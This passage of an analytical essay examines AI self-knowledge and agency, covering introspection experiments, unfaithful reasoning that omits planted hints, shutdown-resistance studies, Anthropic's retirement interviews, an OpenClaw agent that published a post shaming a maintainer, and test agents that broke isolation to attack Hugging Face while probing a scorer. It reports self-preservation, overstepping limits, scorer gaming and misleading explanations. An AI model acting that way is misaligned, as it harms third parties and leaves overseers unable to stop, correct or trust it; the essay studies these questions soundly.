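Lloyd's questions can't establish whether a language model can predict its own behaviour, because the model may answer by imitating what people write about themselves. When the delivery robot writes "I will resume the delivery at 40 percent", the sentence may not be based on any information about what the robot will do.

Experimenters therefore look for privileged access, meaning information a system has about itself that an outsider can't get by watching it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of people knowing they are hungry without having to observe their own behavior.

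Correct self-reports can be mistaken for evidence of privileged access. In 2025, Comsa and Shanahan reported that a language model could correctly name its own temperature setting after writing a single sentence. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model that has to write a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the real setting is, and a second model that sees the same prompt and sentence guesses just as well. The first model was apparently inferring the temperature from the sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, also cites a finding that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'.

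### Predicting its own answers

The best-known test of self-prediction, first released in 2024, compares a model with a well-informed outsider. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models hypothetical questions about themselves. For example, a model had to predict the second letter of its answer if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The researchers asked about a letter because a model could get the whole word right by ignoring the hypothetical and completing the sentence. They didn't let the models write out their reasoning before answering.

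Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on kinds of task not in this training rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. For the comparison, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the outsider |
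|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the advantage can't just reflect which of them is more capable. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. In the older GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

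In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, without giving it any new hypothetical questions. On prompts where its answers had changed, it predicted its new answer 35.4 percent of the time and its old one 21.7 percent. A model that had only memorised a description of itself should have kept predicting the old answers.

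The researchers suspect that the model simulates itself, partly running the computation that produces "Fuji" and then reading off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. It also fits Lloyd's argument that there is in general no shortcut to predicting one's own decisions. The delivery robot's forecast that it will resume its errand in an hour is much more like predicting the story than predicting the letter, because a lot of text and many camera images will come in between.

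The main rival explanation is similarity. Someone who predicts other people's lunch orders by asking herself what she would have will do better with her twin than with a stranger, even if she can't see into her twin's mind. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so the same method works best when it predicts itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) criticises Binder's experiment for not controlling for this, and for finding strong results only after training. The study compared models' judgements on matters such as whether a sentence was grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the results from 21 models indicated that any match between judgements and probabilities came from general similarity between models.

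If Binder's models do simulate themselves, though, similarity is not really a competing explanation, because a simulation is accurate when it closely resembles its target. The similarity explanation just means that the model has no inner view of its own workings. That may not matter for planning, because a robot needs accurate forecasts of its own behaviour, however it arrives at them.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a newer result that is harder to reconcile with Binder's conclusion. It describes a similar comparison, which trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Training helped a lot, but each model judged claims about the other as well as the other did itself, so everything the training taught about either model was equally available to an outsider. Size or general ability may explain the difference from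 Binder's result, because these models are much smaller than the ones that did well in Binder's experiment, and GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage there. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) instead tests models on their own arbitrary preferences, which general knowledge of how language models behave should not reveal.

### Noticing an injected concept

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a model's reports about itself by planting a concept in the model, so that the correct report was known in advance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the method, which Lindsey first published in 2025. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The experimenter records the activations when the model reads "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activations for similar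 requests about other words. The difference roughly represents the concept of bread. The experimenter then tells the model that someone may be injecting thoughts, adds these numbers to its activations during an unrelated conversation, and asks whether it notices an injected thought.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. With the best layer and strength of injection, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. None of the standard Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. The model failed on most injection trials, and some of the failures were strange. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

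To test whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, so another prompt invited it to talk about any concept it chose if it noticed nothing. It still succeeded in 9 of 50 trials. When the prompt didn't explain the experiment and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested introspection in 2 of 50 trials.

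Another of these experiments bears on whether a model treats its actions as its own, which Keshet denies it can do. The experimenter put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But if the experimenter also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on how odd the text looked. This is more than one would expect from Keshet's argument, although the model may only have been checking whether the word matched that state, without representing the state as an intention. The experiment also shows that an outsider can give a model a false sense of having meant something.

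Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal activations. He asked them to write a given sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them. The activations matched the concept of aquariums more closely under the first instruction, but the match was above normal under both. Both instructions contain the word "aquariums", so the word alone can't explain the difference. It is less clear that the models were controlling their activations, because an instruction to think about something may affect activations automatically, much as reading a sad story affects a reader's mood.

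Several groups repeated the detection experiment in 2026 on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The first two columns of figures below are for trials with an injection. For Qwen and Llama, those figures vary with the layer and exclude garbled answers.

| Study and model | Reported a thought | Also named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey: Claude Opus 4.1 | not separated here | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
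| Lederman and Mahowald: Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*: Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same Gemma model with its refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models often detected that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one. Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8 percent of its 4,733 wrong answers, whichever concept the researchers had injected. They conclude that the model detects something odd, then names whatever comes most easily. People may do something similar. In experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

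Lederman and Mahowald's control questions also give reason for caution. Under one strong injection, Qwen said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. But at some layers it reported injections into itself clearly more often than it gave any of these false answers, and they base their case on those layers.

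*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how models detect injected concepts. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely different parts of the model. The version of Gemma trained only to predict text lacked this circuit, and it reported detecting a thought in about 40 percent of trials, with or without an injection. Another model, OLMo, began to distinguish the two kinds of trial only after training on pairs of answers in which graders had preferred one. Further training and the removal of refusals both made detection much more frequent, so the low rates in the table may partly reflect models' habit of denying that they have thoughts.

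A circuit of this kind reacts to an anomaly without identifying it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that it may not even distinguish a change to the model's activations from an unusual prompt. They added trials in which they injected nothing into the activations but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported these trials as injections. When they were offered "someone manipulated the prompt" as a third answer, Llama did about as well as chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

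Singh and colleagues do not claim that this proves models can't introspect. A person can notice an intrusive thought without knowing where it came from. They argue that we can't tell from a correct report how the model produced it. A one-line rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number is too high would also be right very often. They found a clearer problem in experiments where a model learns to predict labels that researchers derived from its own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words predicted those labels as well as the model did.

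In these experiments, language models showed slightly more self-knowledge than a sceptic would expect, but in a form that would not help the delivery robot much. The experiments also did not test the newest systems. The most recent Claude model Lindsey tested was Opus 4.1, and the follow-ups used open-weight models.

### A word chosen before the model writes it

A language model writes one token at a time, and rhymes are a convenient way to test whether it plans beyond the next one. In an example from *Where's the Plan?* (2026), the first line of a couplet is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the model continues "and hoped that dawn would end the night." Either the model wrote "and hoped that dawn would end the" and then picked a word that rhymed, or it planned to end on "night" and wrote the line to lead there.

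Researchers can look for a plan by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the final word of the next line from the activations at the end of the first line. Success would be weak evidence, because "fright" leaves few likely rhymes and the probe could be detecting the rhyme sound of the line the model has just read. *Where's the Plan?* therefore uses a stricter test, in which the experimenter replaces the activations at that point with ones from a run that was heading for a different rhyme. If the model then tends to end its line with the other rhyme, the activations at that point help determine how the line ends.

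*What's the plan?* (2026) separates planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of the word it is aiming for. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words that come before. The researchers measured both on 1,050 lines of verse and on 500 questions whose intended answers were 20 different nouns. They report evidence of implicit planning across 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so even quite small models seem to plan a little. The patterns resembled those Anthropic had earlier found in its Haiku model.

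A model that picks "dawn" because the line will end in "night" chooses an earlier word to suit a later one, which is a small case of control over outcomes. But this doesn't meet McCarthy's standard, because a model could aim at one rhyme without comparing it with any other. It may also have learned to do this from the work of poets who did compare rhymes. And a line of verse is only about ten tokens long, while the robot's errand lasts for hours and depends on notes it writes to itself.

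Concepts that a model has not written down also affect its reasoning. Anthropic found a set of internal patterns in Claude that it calls the J-space. When the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers stopped Claude from using these patterns, it still chatted normally but lost its more demanding abilities. The owner of a robot therefore can't read all of the reasoning that steers its model's answers, because some of it happens outside the text.

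### Giving the real reason

If the delivery robot writes that it turned back because its battery was low, that may not be the actual reason. Researchers test such explanations by introducing a cause themselves. They ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert chose answer C. If the model switches to C when the note is there, the note almost certainly caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

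When a hint or bias influences a language model's answer, the model's stated reasoning usually doesn't mention it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. In related work, models that researchers had biased towards an answer generally justified it with a plausible argument that didn't mention the bias.

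This doesn't establish that the models were unaware of the hint. A student who copies from a neighbour also leaves that out of her written working, and training that rewards tidy arguments could teach a model to do the same. Asking a model directly what it would have answered without the hint is a better test of what it knows, but the findings conflict. According to *Would this change your answer?*, Binder's team found no privileged access in tests with hints, while Li and colleagues did find some in 2026.

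Results are more encouraging when researchers know the causes of a model's decisions because they trained them in. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to weigh the features of a decision by randomly generated amounts. The models then reported those amounts accurately. Since the amounts were random, general knowledge about sensible choices would not have helped. The models may still have recalled a stored fact about themselves rather than observed the decision as they made it.

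*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations help others predict its behaviour. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more useful for prediction in every family, including Gemma 3, whose models write no separate reasoning to consult afterwards. The researchers interpret this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the result may not require self-knowledge, because the same weights produce both the explanation and the behaviour. A model that tends to favour low prices will both choose cheap things and write about price, without examining itself.

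An agent whose explanations are unreliable may still have causal control, since people whose explanations are wrong still act on their beliefs and desires. But unreliable explanations weaken answerability, the milder kind of responsibility that Pereboom keeps, because pressing a robot for its reasons achieves little if the text it produces has no connection with them.

### Goals that change with the wording

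If a trivial change of wording changes what an agent does, the case for causal control is weaker. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, says that a system has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly across a range of environments to achieve coherent goals. He warns that language models may adapt for arbitrary reasons, including irrelevant features of the prompt.

Variation between runs is less of a worry than variation between wordings. Suppose that the delivery robot recharges first in 88 of 100 runs when its owner writes "Please take the medicine upstairs" and in 87 of 100 when she writes "The medicine needs to go upstairs". Its individual choices vary, but it has a stable tendency. If the second wording reduced the figure to 30, one would have to ask what the robot was really aiming at. (These figures are invented.)

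A model can even learn its own tendencies. In one of Binder's examples, a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. If it could predict its own behaviour accurately, it would give a 70 percent probability to "a" as the second letter. Training Llama on its own behaviour improved its score on such predictions from 23.0 to 8.7, where lower is better. The outside model only reached 21.3 with equivalent training.

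Wording can greatly change a model's answer when little is at stake. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B gives "apple" a probability of 97 percent in response to "Name a word", but only 21 percent in response to "Say a word". The choice of "apple" is not a considered preference, and a model with unstable favourite words could still be firm about medicine. But the result shows why one answer to one question is poor evidence of what a model prefers. A better test would use many paraphrases of each question, run each one many times, and include choices where the model must give up something else to keep to its preference.

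If the robot's choice did change with the wording, the wording might be changing the robot's plan, and the plan might still determine what it does. Each run would then pass List's test for causal control, but it would be hard to attribute a lasting goal to the robot across runs. Alternatively, the action might change while the plan stayed the same, in which case the plan would not be controlling the action. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by comparing the written plans with the actions.

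Frankfurt also asks whether an agent endorses its goals, so stable goals would not be enough for him. Ward wrote in 2025 that he knew of no work evaluating whether an AI system can reflect on its own aims and change as a result.

### Acting to stay switched on

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) and Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describe tests in which some models, including one controlling a robot dog, acted to avoid being switched off. This behavior does not by itself show that the models want to survive.

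Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks there is a more mundane explanation. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the team's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar test. The model had a set of maths problems to finish, and partway through it learned that continuing as instructed would shut it down before it could hand in its answers. This gave it two conflicting instructions. In its reasoning, it wrote about finding a way to complete its main task or at least not lose its work. The team then varied the situation and ran each version 1,000 times.

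| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

Even an attempt to hand in the answers early counted as failing to comply. With the clearer instructions, two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all of their 500 runs per version. A perfect score in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. But a strong drive to survive should have been visible when the model read that a newer one would replace it.

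Clear instructions have not always worked so well. In more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, the part of the input that normally holds standing instructions. In simulated tests with the robot dog, explicit instructions reduced interference but did not eliminate it. In Google DeepMind's version of the test, Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than DeepMind's own. DeepMind takes this as further evidence that wording is what matters.

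Attributing disobedience to unclear instructions can become circular. If every instruction that a model disobeys counts as unclear, no result could be evidence against the explanation. Researchers could avoid this by first asking people which of the two instructions takes priority. If nearly everyone agrees and the model still disobeys, ambiguity is a poor explanation.

A reader who commented on the analysis raised a different objection, that staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a capable agent will tend to find reasons to stay on, and a clear order may only outweigh those reasons without removing them. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that only the first is needed to explain the results. The researcher seems right on this narrower point. A robot that stays on to deliver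 the medicine chooses that action for its predicted result and need not care about its own continuation, just as the mouse in Kenton's example cared about its position only because of the cheese. But the reader's worry about safety still applies, because the owner can't switch the robot off in either case.

The same method of breaking the link between means and end would help to separate the two readings.

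| Change to the test | If the model only wants to finish its task | If it also values staying on |
|---|---|---|
| Another system will complete the task | It stops resisting | Some resistance remains |
| Something else threatens the task equally | It tries equally hard to prevent that | It tries harder to prevent shutdown |
| There is no task, and nobody has asked it to shut down or stay on | It has no consistent preference | It tends to choose staying on |

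The last of these matters because Google DeepMind always told the model to shut down, even when the task was finished. If the model had a mild preference for staying on but obeyed any direct order, the results would not have shown it, and the team accepts that such a preference may exist. A model could also choose to stay on because robots in stories do, so researchers would have to repeat the question in many wordings and make the model give something up for its choice.

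Such experiments would also have to make the threat of shutdown believable. Of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, 33 percent included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle it was supposed to solve. The figure was 89 percent when Gemini had been told in advance that it must allow shutdown. Runs in which a model treats the message as part of a puzzle give little evidence about what it would do if it treated the threat as real.

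## Who controls the future of a deployed agent

Researchers disagree about why some models interfered with the switch in the shutdown tests, but they agree that it belonged to someone else. Operators can likewise stop agents in ordinary use, and other people decide most of what else will happen to those agents.

### What settles an agent's future

Suppose the household robot's manufacturer rents the language model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The robot's future then depends on at least seven things, and three parties share the decisions about them.

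| What settles the future | Who usually decides | What the agent can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The owner, within limits set by the manufacturer | Its sub-goals and the order of steps |
| Memory | The manufacturer designs the storage, and the owner can usually wipe it | What it writes in its notes |
| Running time | The owner, and whoever pays for the computing | When to recharge, and sometimes when to wake up next |
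| Permissions | The owner and the manufacturer | It can ask for more |
| Copying | The developer, which runs as many copies as customers pay for | In some systems, it can start temporary helpers |
| Retraining | The developer | Nothing directly, though its logs may become training data |
| Retirement | The developer for the model, the manufacturer for the robot | It can state a preference if somebody asks |

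Somebody has delegated every choice in the right-hand column to the agent. A robot that sets its own alarm affects when it next runs, and it may choose the time sensibly, but the owner can cancel the alarm and the robot can't prevent this.

If the manufacturer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer can't retire or retrain that copy. The manufacturer has more control as a result, but the robot has no more than before.

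The table covers who is entitled to decide, which may differ from who is able to. An agent with access to its own instruction file can rewrite its goals even if nobody meant to let it, and one with a company's passwords can do much more than its task requires.

### What Anthropic asks a model before retiring it

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences the model states about future models. It made these commitments partly for safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

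Anthropic tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose responses were mostly neutral about its retirement. They included requests for a standard interview procedure and for more support for users who had become attached to the model. Anthropic acted on both requests but did not commit to acting on such preferences in general.

Anthropic went a little further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers. In its interview, the model expressed interest in continuing to share its reflections. Anthropic suggested a newsletter, the model agreed, and the company set one up. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for later models.

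One way to tell whether Opus 3 had a say is to ask what would have happened if it had answered differently. Its answer about the newsletter presumably mattered, because there would have been no newsletter if it had declined. But nothing in the commitments would have obliged Anthropic to change the retirement date if Opus 3 had objected to being retired. The interview guarantees that a model's preferences are recorded, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

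The preference is also hard to interpret. Anthropic trained the model that stated it and could train a later model to be content with retirement. The only evidence for the preference is a single interview, and a model's answers can change with the wording of the questions.

Keeping the weights makes retirement reversible, but Anthropic would decide whether to run them again. The promise also doesn't cover the notes an agent has built up in somebody's home. If the household robot's model were run again in ten years without its notes, it would have no information about the patient or the medicine.

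### An agent on a timer

Agents that run for days can appear to have more control over their future. OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, stores an agent's memory in ordinary text files and can wake the agent at regular intervals to check for tasks. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* notes that OpenClaw also gives agents broad permissions, often for users who do not understand the security implications.

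In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and tried to shame him into accepting the code. According to Truthdig, the person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that it had acted on its own with little oversight.

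The operator's account, which Shambaugh published, also described how the operator had set up and directed the agent. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had scheduled reminders for it to look for suitable projects, submit code and check for replies. The agent had a blog because the operator had encouraged it to write one. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to reply without asking first. A file describing its personality included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right.

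The operator had set up the agent to wake up, look for work, respond to critics and publish. If the operator was telling the truth, nobody told it to write a post attacking Shambaugh. That is uncertain, because an anonymous person whose agent has just embarrassed them has a motive to play down their own part. But even on the operator's version, the agent added only one bad idea of its own to a routine that someone else had designed.

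The agent could edit its own personality file, and the operator was not sure afterwards where some of the lines had come from. If the agent added the line about not backing down, it changed one of its own standing goals, which is closer to controlling its future than choosing when to wake up. Even then, it would have had no right to keep that goal, because the operator could delete the line or the whole agent at any time.

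### Sub-goals that nobody assigned

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated using records of what the agents had written. In the *Brief independent investigation* that METR published in August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

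People had set the agents' task and decided that a program would score it. An agent trying to score well has a reason to find out what the scorer rewards, and one way to do so is to get into a system that might contain this information. Nobody had asked the agents to take either step, so these sub-goals were their own, even though people had set the task.

Some agents may have got their sub-goals from one another. If an agent joined the attack after reading about it on the board, its plan came from other agents rather than from OpenAI or its own reasoning about the task. Anyone who owns a fleet of robots has to consider this possibility, unlike the owner of a single household robot.

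The agents' reasons are less certain than their actions, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. Still, *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (Verschure, 2026) cites METR's finding that agents facing a task they couldn't solve judged their own utility to be "near zero". The paper says this led them to see no downside to any action, including ending their own run. That fits badly with the idea that they were fighting to survive.

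The agents' surroundings also mattered a great deal. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (Verschure, 2026) states that the harm required an open connection the designers did not know about, and that harmful behaviour fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran inside the safeguards of its ordinary deployment. For a while, the agents had a lot of control over outcomes because nobody had noticed what they could do. They never had any authority over whether they kept running, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it found out.

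### Verschure's six capacities

Paul Verschure, a neuroscientist at Miguel Hernández University in Elche, Spain, thinks people misread such incidents as signs that an AI has a will of its own. In two papers published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* in November 2026, he treats free will as a matter of degree, made up of six capacities for control that he calls "Responsible Autonomy". Science X's *Free will is not an illusion but a control achievement* illustrates these capacities with someone who finds a lost wallet while rushing to work.

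| Capacity | The person who finds the wallet | Verschure on current AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling: thinking beyond the immediate situation | Imagines the owner discovering the loss | Shallow, because the representations it uses are frozen after training |
| Endogenous drive: acting from one's own needs | Wants to get to work on time | Missing, because people supply the objectives |
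| Leeway: generating one's own alternatives | Could look for the owner, go to the police or put up a notice | Missing, because the alternatives are random draws from patterns in human data |
| Normative self-governance: inferring norms and weighing them | Sees that finding the wallet gives no right to its contents | Missing, because training imposes norms that the system can't revise |
| Diachronic integrity: keeping to commitments over time | Has always valued honesty and acts on it now | Approximated by long inputs and added memory |
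| Experiential ownership: registering an action as one's own | Recognises herself as the one who chose | Missing, because nothing compares intention, action and outcome with a self-model |

Verschure says he derived the list of six capacities from the history of philosophy and from what goes wrong when a capacity is absent. Without ownership, for example, a system acts but can't attribute its actions to itself, so we have no basis for blaming it. He thinks all six are necessary, and that a seventh would be needed if someone found a failure that none of them prevents.

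This is a higher standard than List's. The delivery robot might have goals, options and control over its actions, and still fail Verschure's test because it has no needs of its own. Verschure and List are partly answering different questions, since Verschure asks what makes an agent fit to be held accountable, and List treats accountability as requiring more than free will.

Verschure's requirement that an agent have its own drive is also different from the complaint that other people set the robot's goals. On his account, a need belongs to an agent if the agent is regulating its own viability. A hungry person suffers if she doesn't eat, but if the medicine is late, it is the patient who is worse off, not the robot.

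Verschure is less consistent about manipulation. In the first paper, he rejects Pereboom's four cases partly because they require an agent that meets historical conditions on control even though someone else wrote its values, which he calls a paradox. In the second, he writes that engineers shape the reasons of AI systems every day through training, so Pereboom's case is no longer a thought experiment for machines. He accepts that an indoctrinated agent could pass his test. To find out whether a norm really belongs to an agent, he suggests checking whether it depends on the experiences that formed it and changes when the agent's own errors count against it, but he leaves this check to later work.

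### Changing the mechanism to see whether the choice changes

Verschure's proposed test, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA), assumes that a system has neither autonomy nor responsibility until each is demonstrated. The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* gives the example of a system that always obeys a rule. A filter might be blocking forbidden outputs, or the system might be weighing the rule against other priorities as it decides. Its behaviour would look the same either way, so a researcher has to change the system's internal process and see whether the decision shifts as predicted.

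One of Verschure's equations shows what such a prediction looks like. In his model, an agent carries out a plan only if three conditions hold: the parts of the plan fit together, the agent's model of the world has been reliable enough, and

|A| ≥ θ₀ + η × C

*A* is the plan's expected benefit to the agent's needs minus its expected harm. *C* is conflict, which is high when the plan strongly attracts and repels the agent at the same time. θ₀ is the base threshold, and η sets how much conflict raises it.

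Suppose that someone built the delivery robot this way, with θ₀ at 0.3 and η at 0.5. The plan to deliver first has a net value of 0.5 and a conflict of 0.2, so the threshold is 0.4 and the robot sets off. Now the experimenter makes the delivery more urgent and the battery weaker by matching amounts. The net value is still 0.5, but conflict rises to 0.6 and the threshold to 0.6. The robot should hold back and look for another plan. (All these numbers are invented.)

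Even if the robot hesitates and writes that it feels torn, Verschure counts the hesitation as mimicry unless something like the threshold changed inside the robot first. This test uses the same idea as the experiment in which an engineer gives the robot a false battery reading, but here the engineer also changes and measures the steps between the reading and the action.

He also has a formula for ownership. It compares what an agent intended with what happened on two measures, which are progress towards the goal and the accuracy of each movement:

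ownership = (1 − κ) × q(progress) + κ × q(movement)

Each *q* is 1 while the error stays within the agent's usual tolerance and falls in proportion beyond that, so an error of twice the tolerance gives 0.5. The weight κ is 1 divided by the number of steps left. If the robot is on course ten steps from the charger and its wheels slip by twice the usual amount, its ownership score is 0.95. If the same slip happens on the last step, the score is 0.5.

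The formula fits some evidence about how people come to own their actions. Verschure reports an experiment in which researchers enhanced stroke patients' movements of a weak arm in line with what the patients were trying to do. The patients still regarded the movements as their own, and they used the arm more afterwards. But a robot vacuum that plans a route and measures its wheel slip could calculate the same score, and few people would say that it owned its actions. Verschure can reply that ownership counts towards freedom only together with the other five capacities, but then the formula by itself is a poor test of ownership.

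The larger practical obstacle is that companies don't usually let outsiders change the insides of their models. Without that access, a researcher can only vary the situation, for instance by writing a prompt that should create conflict, and draw more cautious conclusions. When the relevant mechanism can't be read closely enough, the verdict is "not identified", which is neither a pass nor a fail. Open-weight models avoid this problem, although a researcher would first have to find out which of their internal states, if any, act as a threshold.

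### The verdict on the 2026 incidents

Verschure first applied the test to the security incidents of mid-2026, drawing on reports by OpenAI, METR and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models broke into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In a statement to Science X, Verschure says the systems in two incidents "fell short on at least three of the six capacities", which points to failures by their developers. The three were drive, normative self-governance and ownership, and he lists the others as not identified.

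The evidence on drive is reasonable. If the agents really treated ending their own run as no loss, they don't seem to have had needs that continuing would have met.

Verschure's argument about norms is more doubtful. He cites Anthropic's finding that rates of harmful behaviour fell from between 31 and 82 percent when the scenario was unmistakably real, and that malicious uploads stopped. He concludes that the models were responding to the test's framing and had no norm of their own. But an actor who would stab a colleague with a rubber knife and refuse to use a steel one is following a norm against hurting people. We would expect this drop if the models gave some weight to real harm. The fact that harmful behaviour remained in the tens of percent is stronger evidence against them than the drop.

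Verschure argues that a model's written reasoning is not an account of authorship, because human raters shaped it and it isn't the state that produced the action. That is a good reason not to accept such text as evidence that a model owns its actions. But it doesn't show that the model lacks ownership, so by his own rules the verdict should be "not identified". Lindsey found some evidence for ownership, since injecting a concept into Claude could lead it to accept an out-of-place word as intended. The injection changed an internal state and shifted what the model attributed to itself, as Verschure's test requires, although this falls well short of a complete comparison between intention and outcome.

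The incidents do not overturn Verschure's starting assumption that the systems have neither autonomy nor responsibility. He says they confirm it, but that is too strong, because half the capacities went unmeasured and the rest were measured without changing any mechanism inside the agents. His practical conclusion that the people who ran the tests were at fault needs much less support. They left a connection open and gave the agents a task that rewarded finding it, which would be their failure whatever the agents were like inside. This does not settle who is legally liable.

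### What exists so far, and who would hold the switch

Tests of Verschure's work have mostly examined the older theory behind it, Distributed Adaptive Control, which he has developed since the early 1990s. He counts more than 370 studies derived from it, including computer models, animal experiments, robots and stroke rehabilitation. He reports that patients who followed a rehabilitation programme based on the theory recovered better than patients on standard treatment. These findings support some components of the theory, but they do not establish that the six capacities together make up free will.

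The rest is a proposal, since no system has gone through the full ESRA suite and nobody has yet built the complete architecture to Verschure's specification. His profiles of a typical person and a typical AI system are predictions, as are the claims that each of the six capacities is necessary, that each can fail separately and that together they are enough. The ADA-Collab project is meant to build an agent with needs of its own and compare it with one that follows externally supplied rules. Verschure predicts that the rule-following agent will obey norms just as well in simple tasks but fail on drive, leeway and ownership. He says that his theory is wrong if that agent fails on none of the six capacities or on all of them.

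Verschure thinks an agent that passed the first set of tests may resist an authorised shutdown, because it would have real needs and a shutdown would threaten its viability. Any norm it had learned, including one about accepting shutdown, would be one value among others, and a strong enough need could outweigh it. He therefore proposes a second set of tests, ESRA-S, to check that the deployer can stop the machine and that some of its norms are fixed so that learning can't change them. Verschure doesn't think being stoppable would help make the agent autonomous, since a person is no less autonomous for having no off switch. He includes these tests so that deployers can still govern the agent.

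## How a language model controls a robot

Verschure's test requires researchers to change the mechanism behind an agent's choice. In a robot, they would first have to find that mechanism, because a language model usually runs only part of the machine. The language model plans the delivery robot's errand, but other programs, which run much faster, steer it around furniture. In a legged robot, such programs also keep it upright.

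### Layers that run at different speeds

The American company Figure has published rates for some of the software in its humanoid robots. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the software has three layers:

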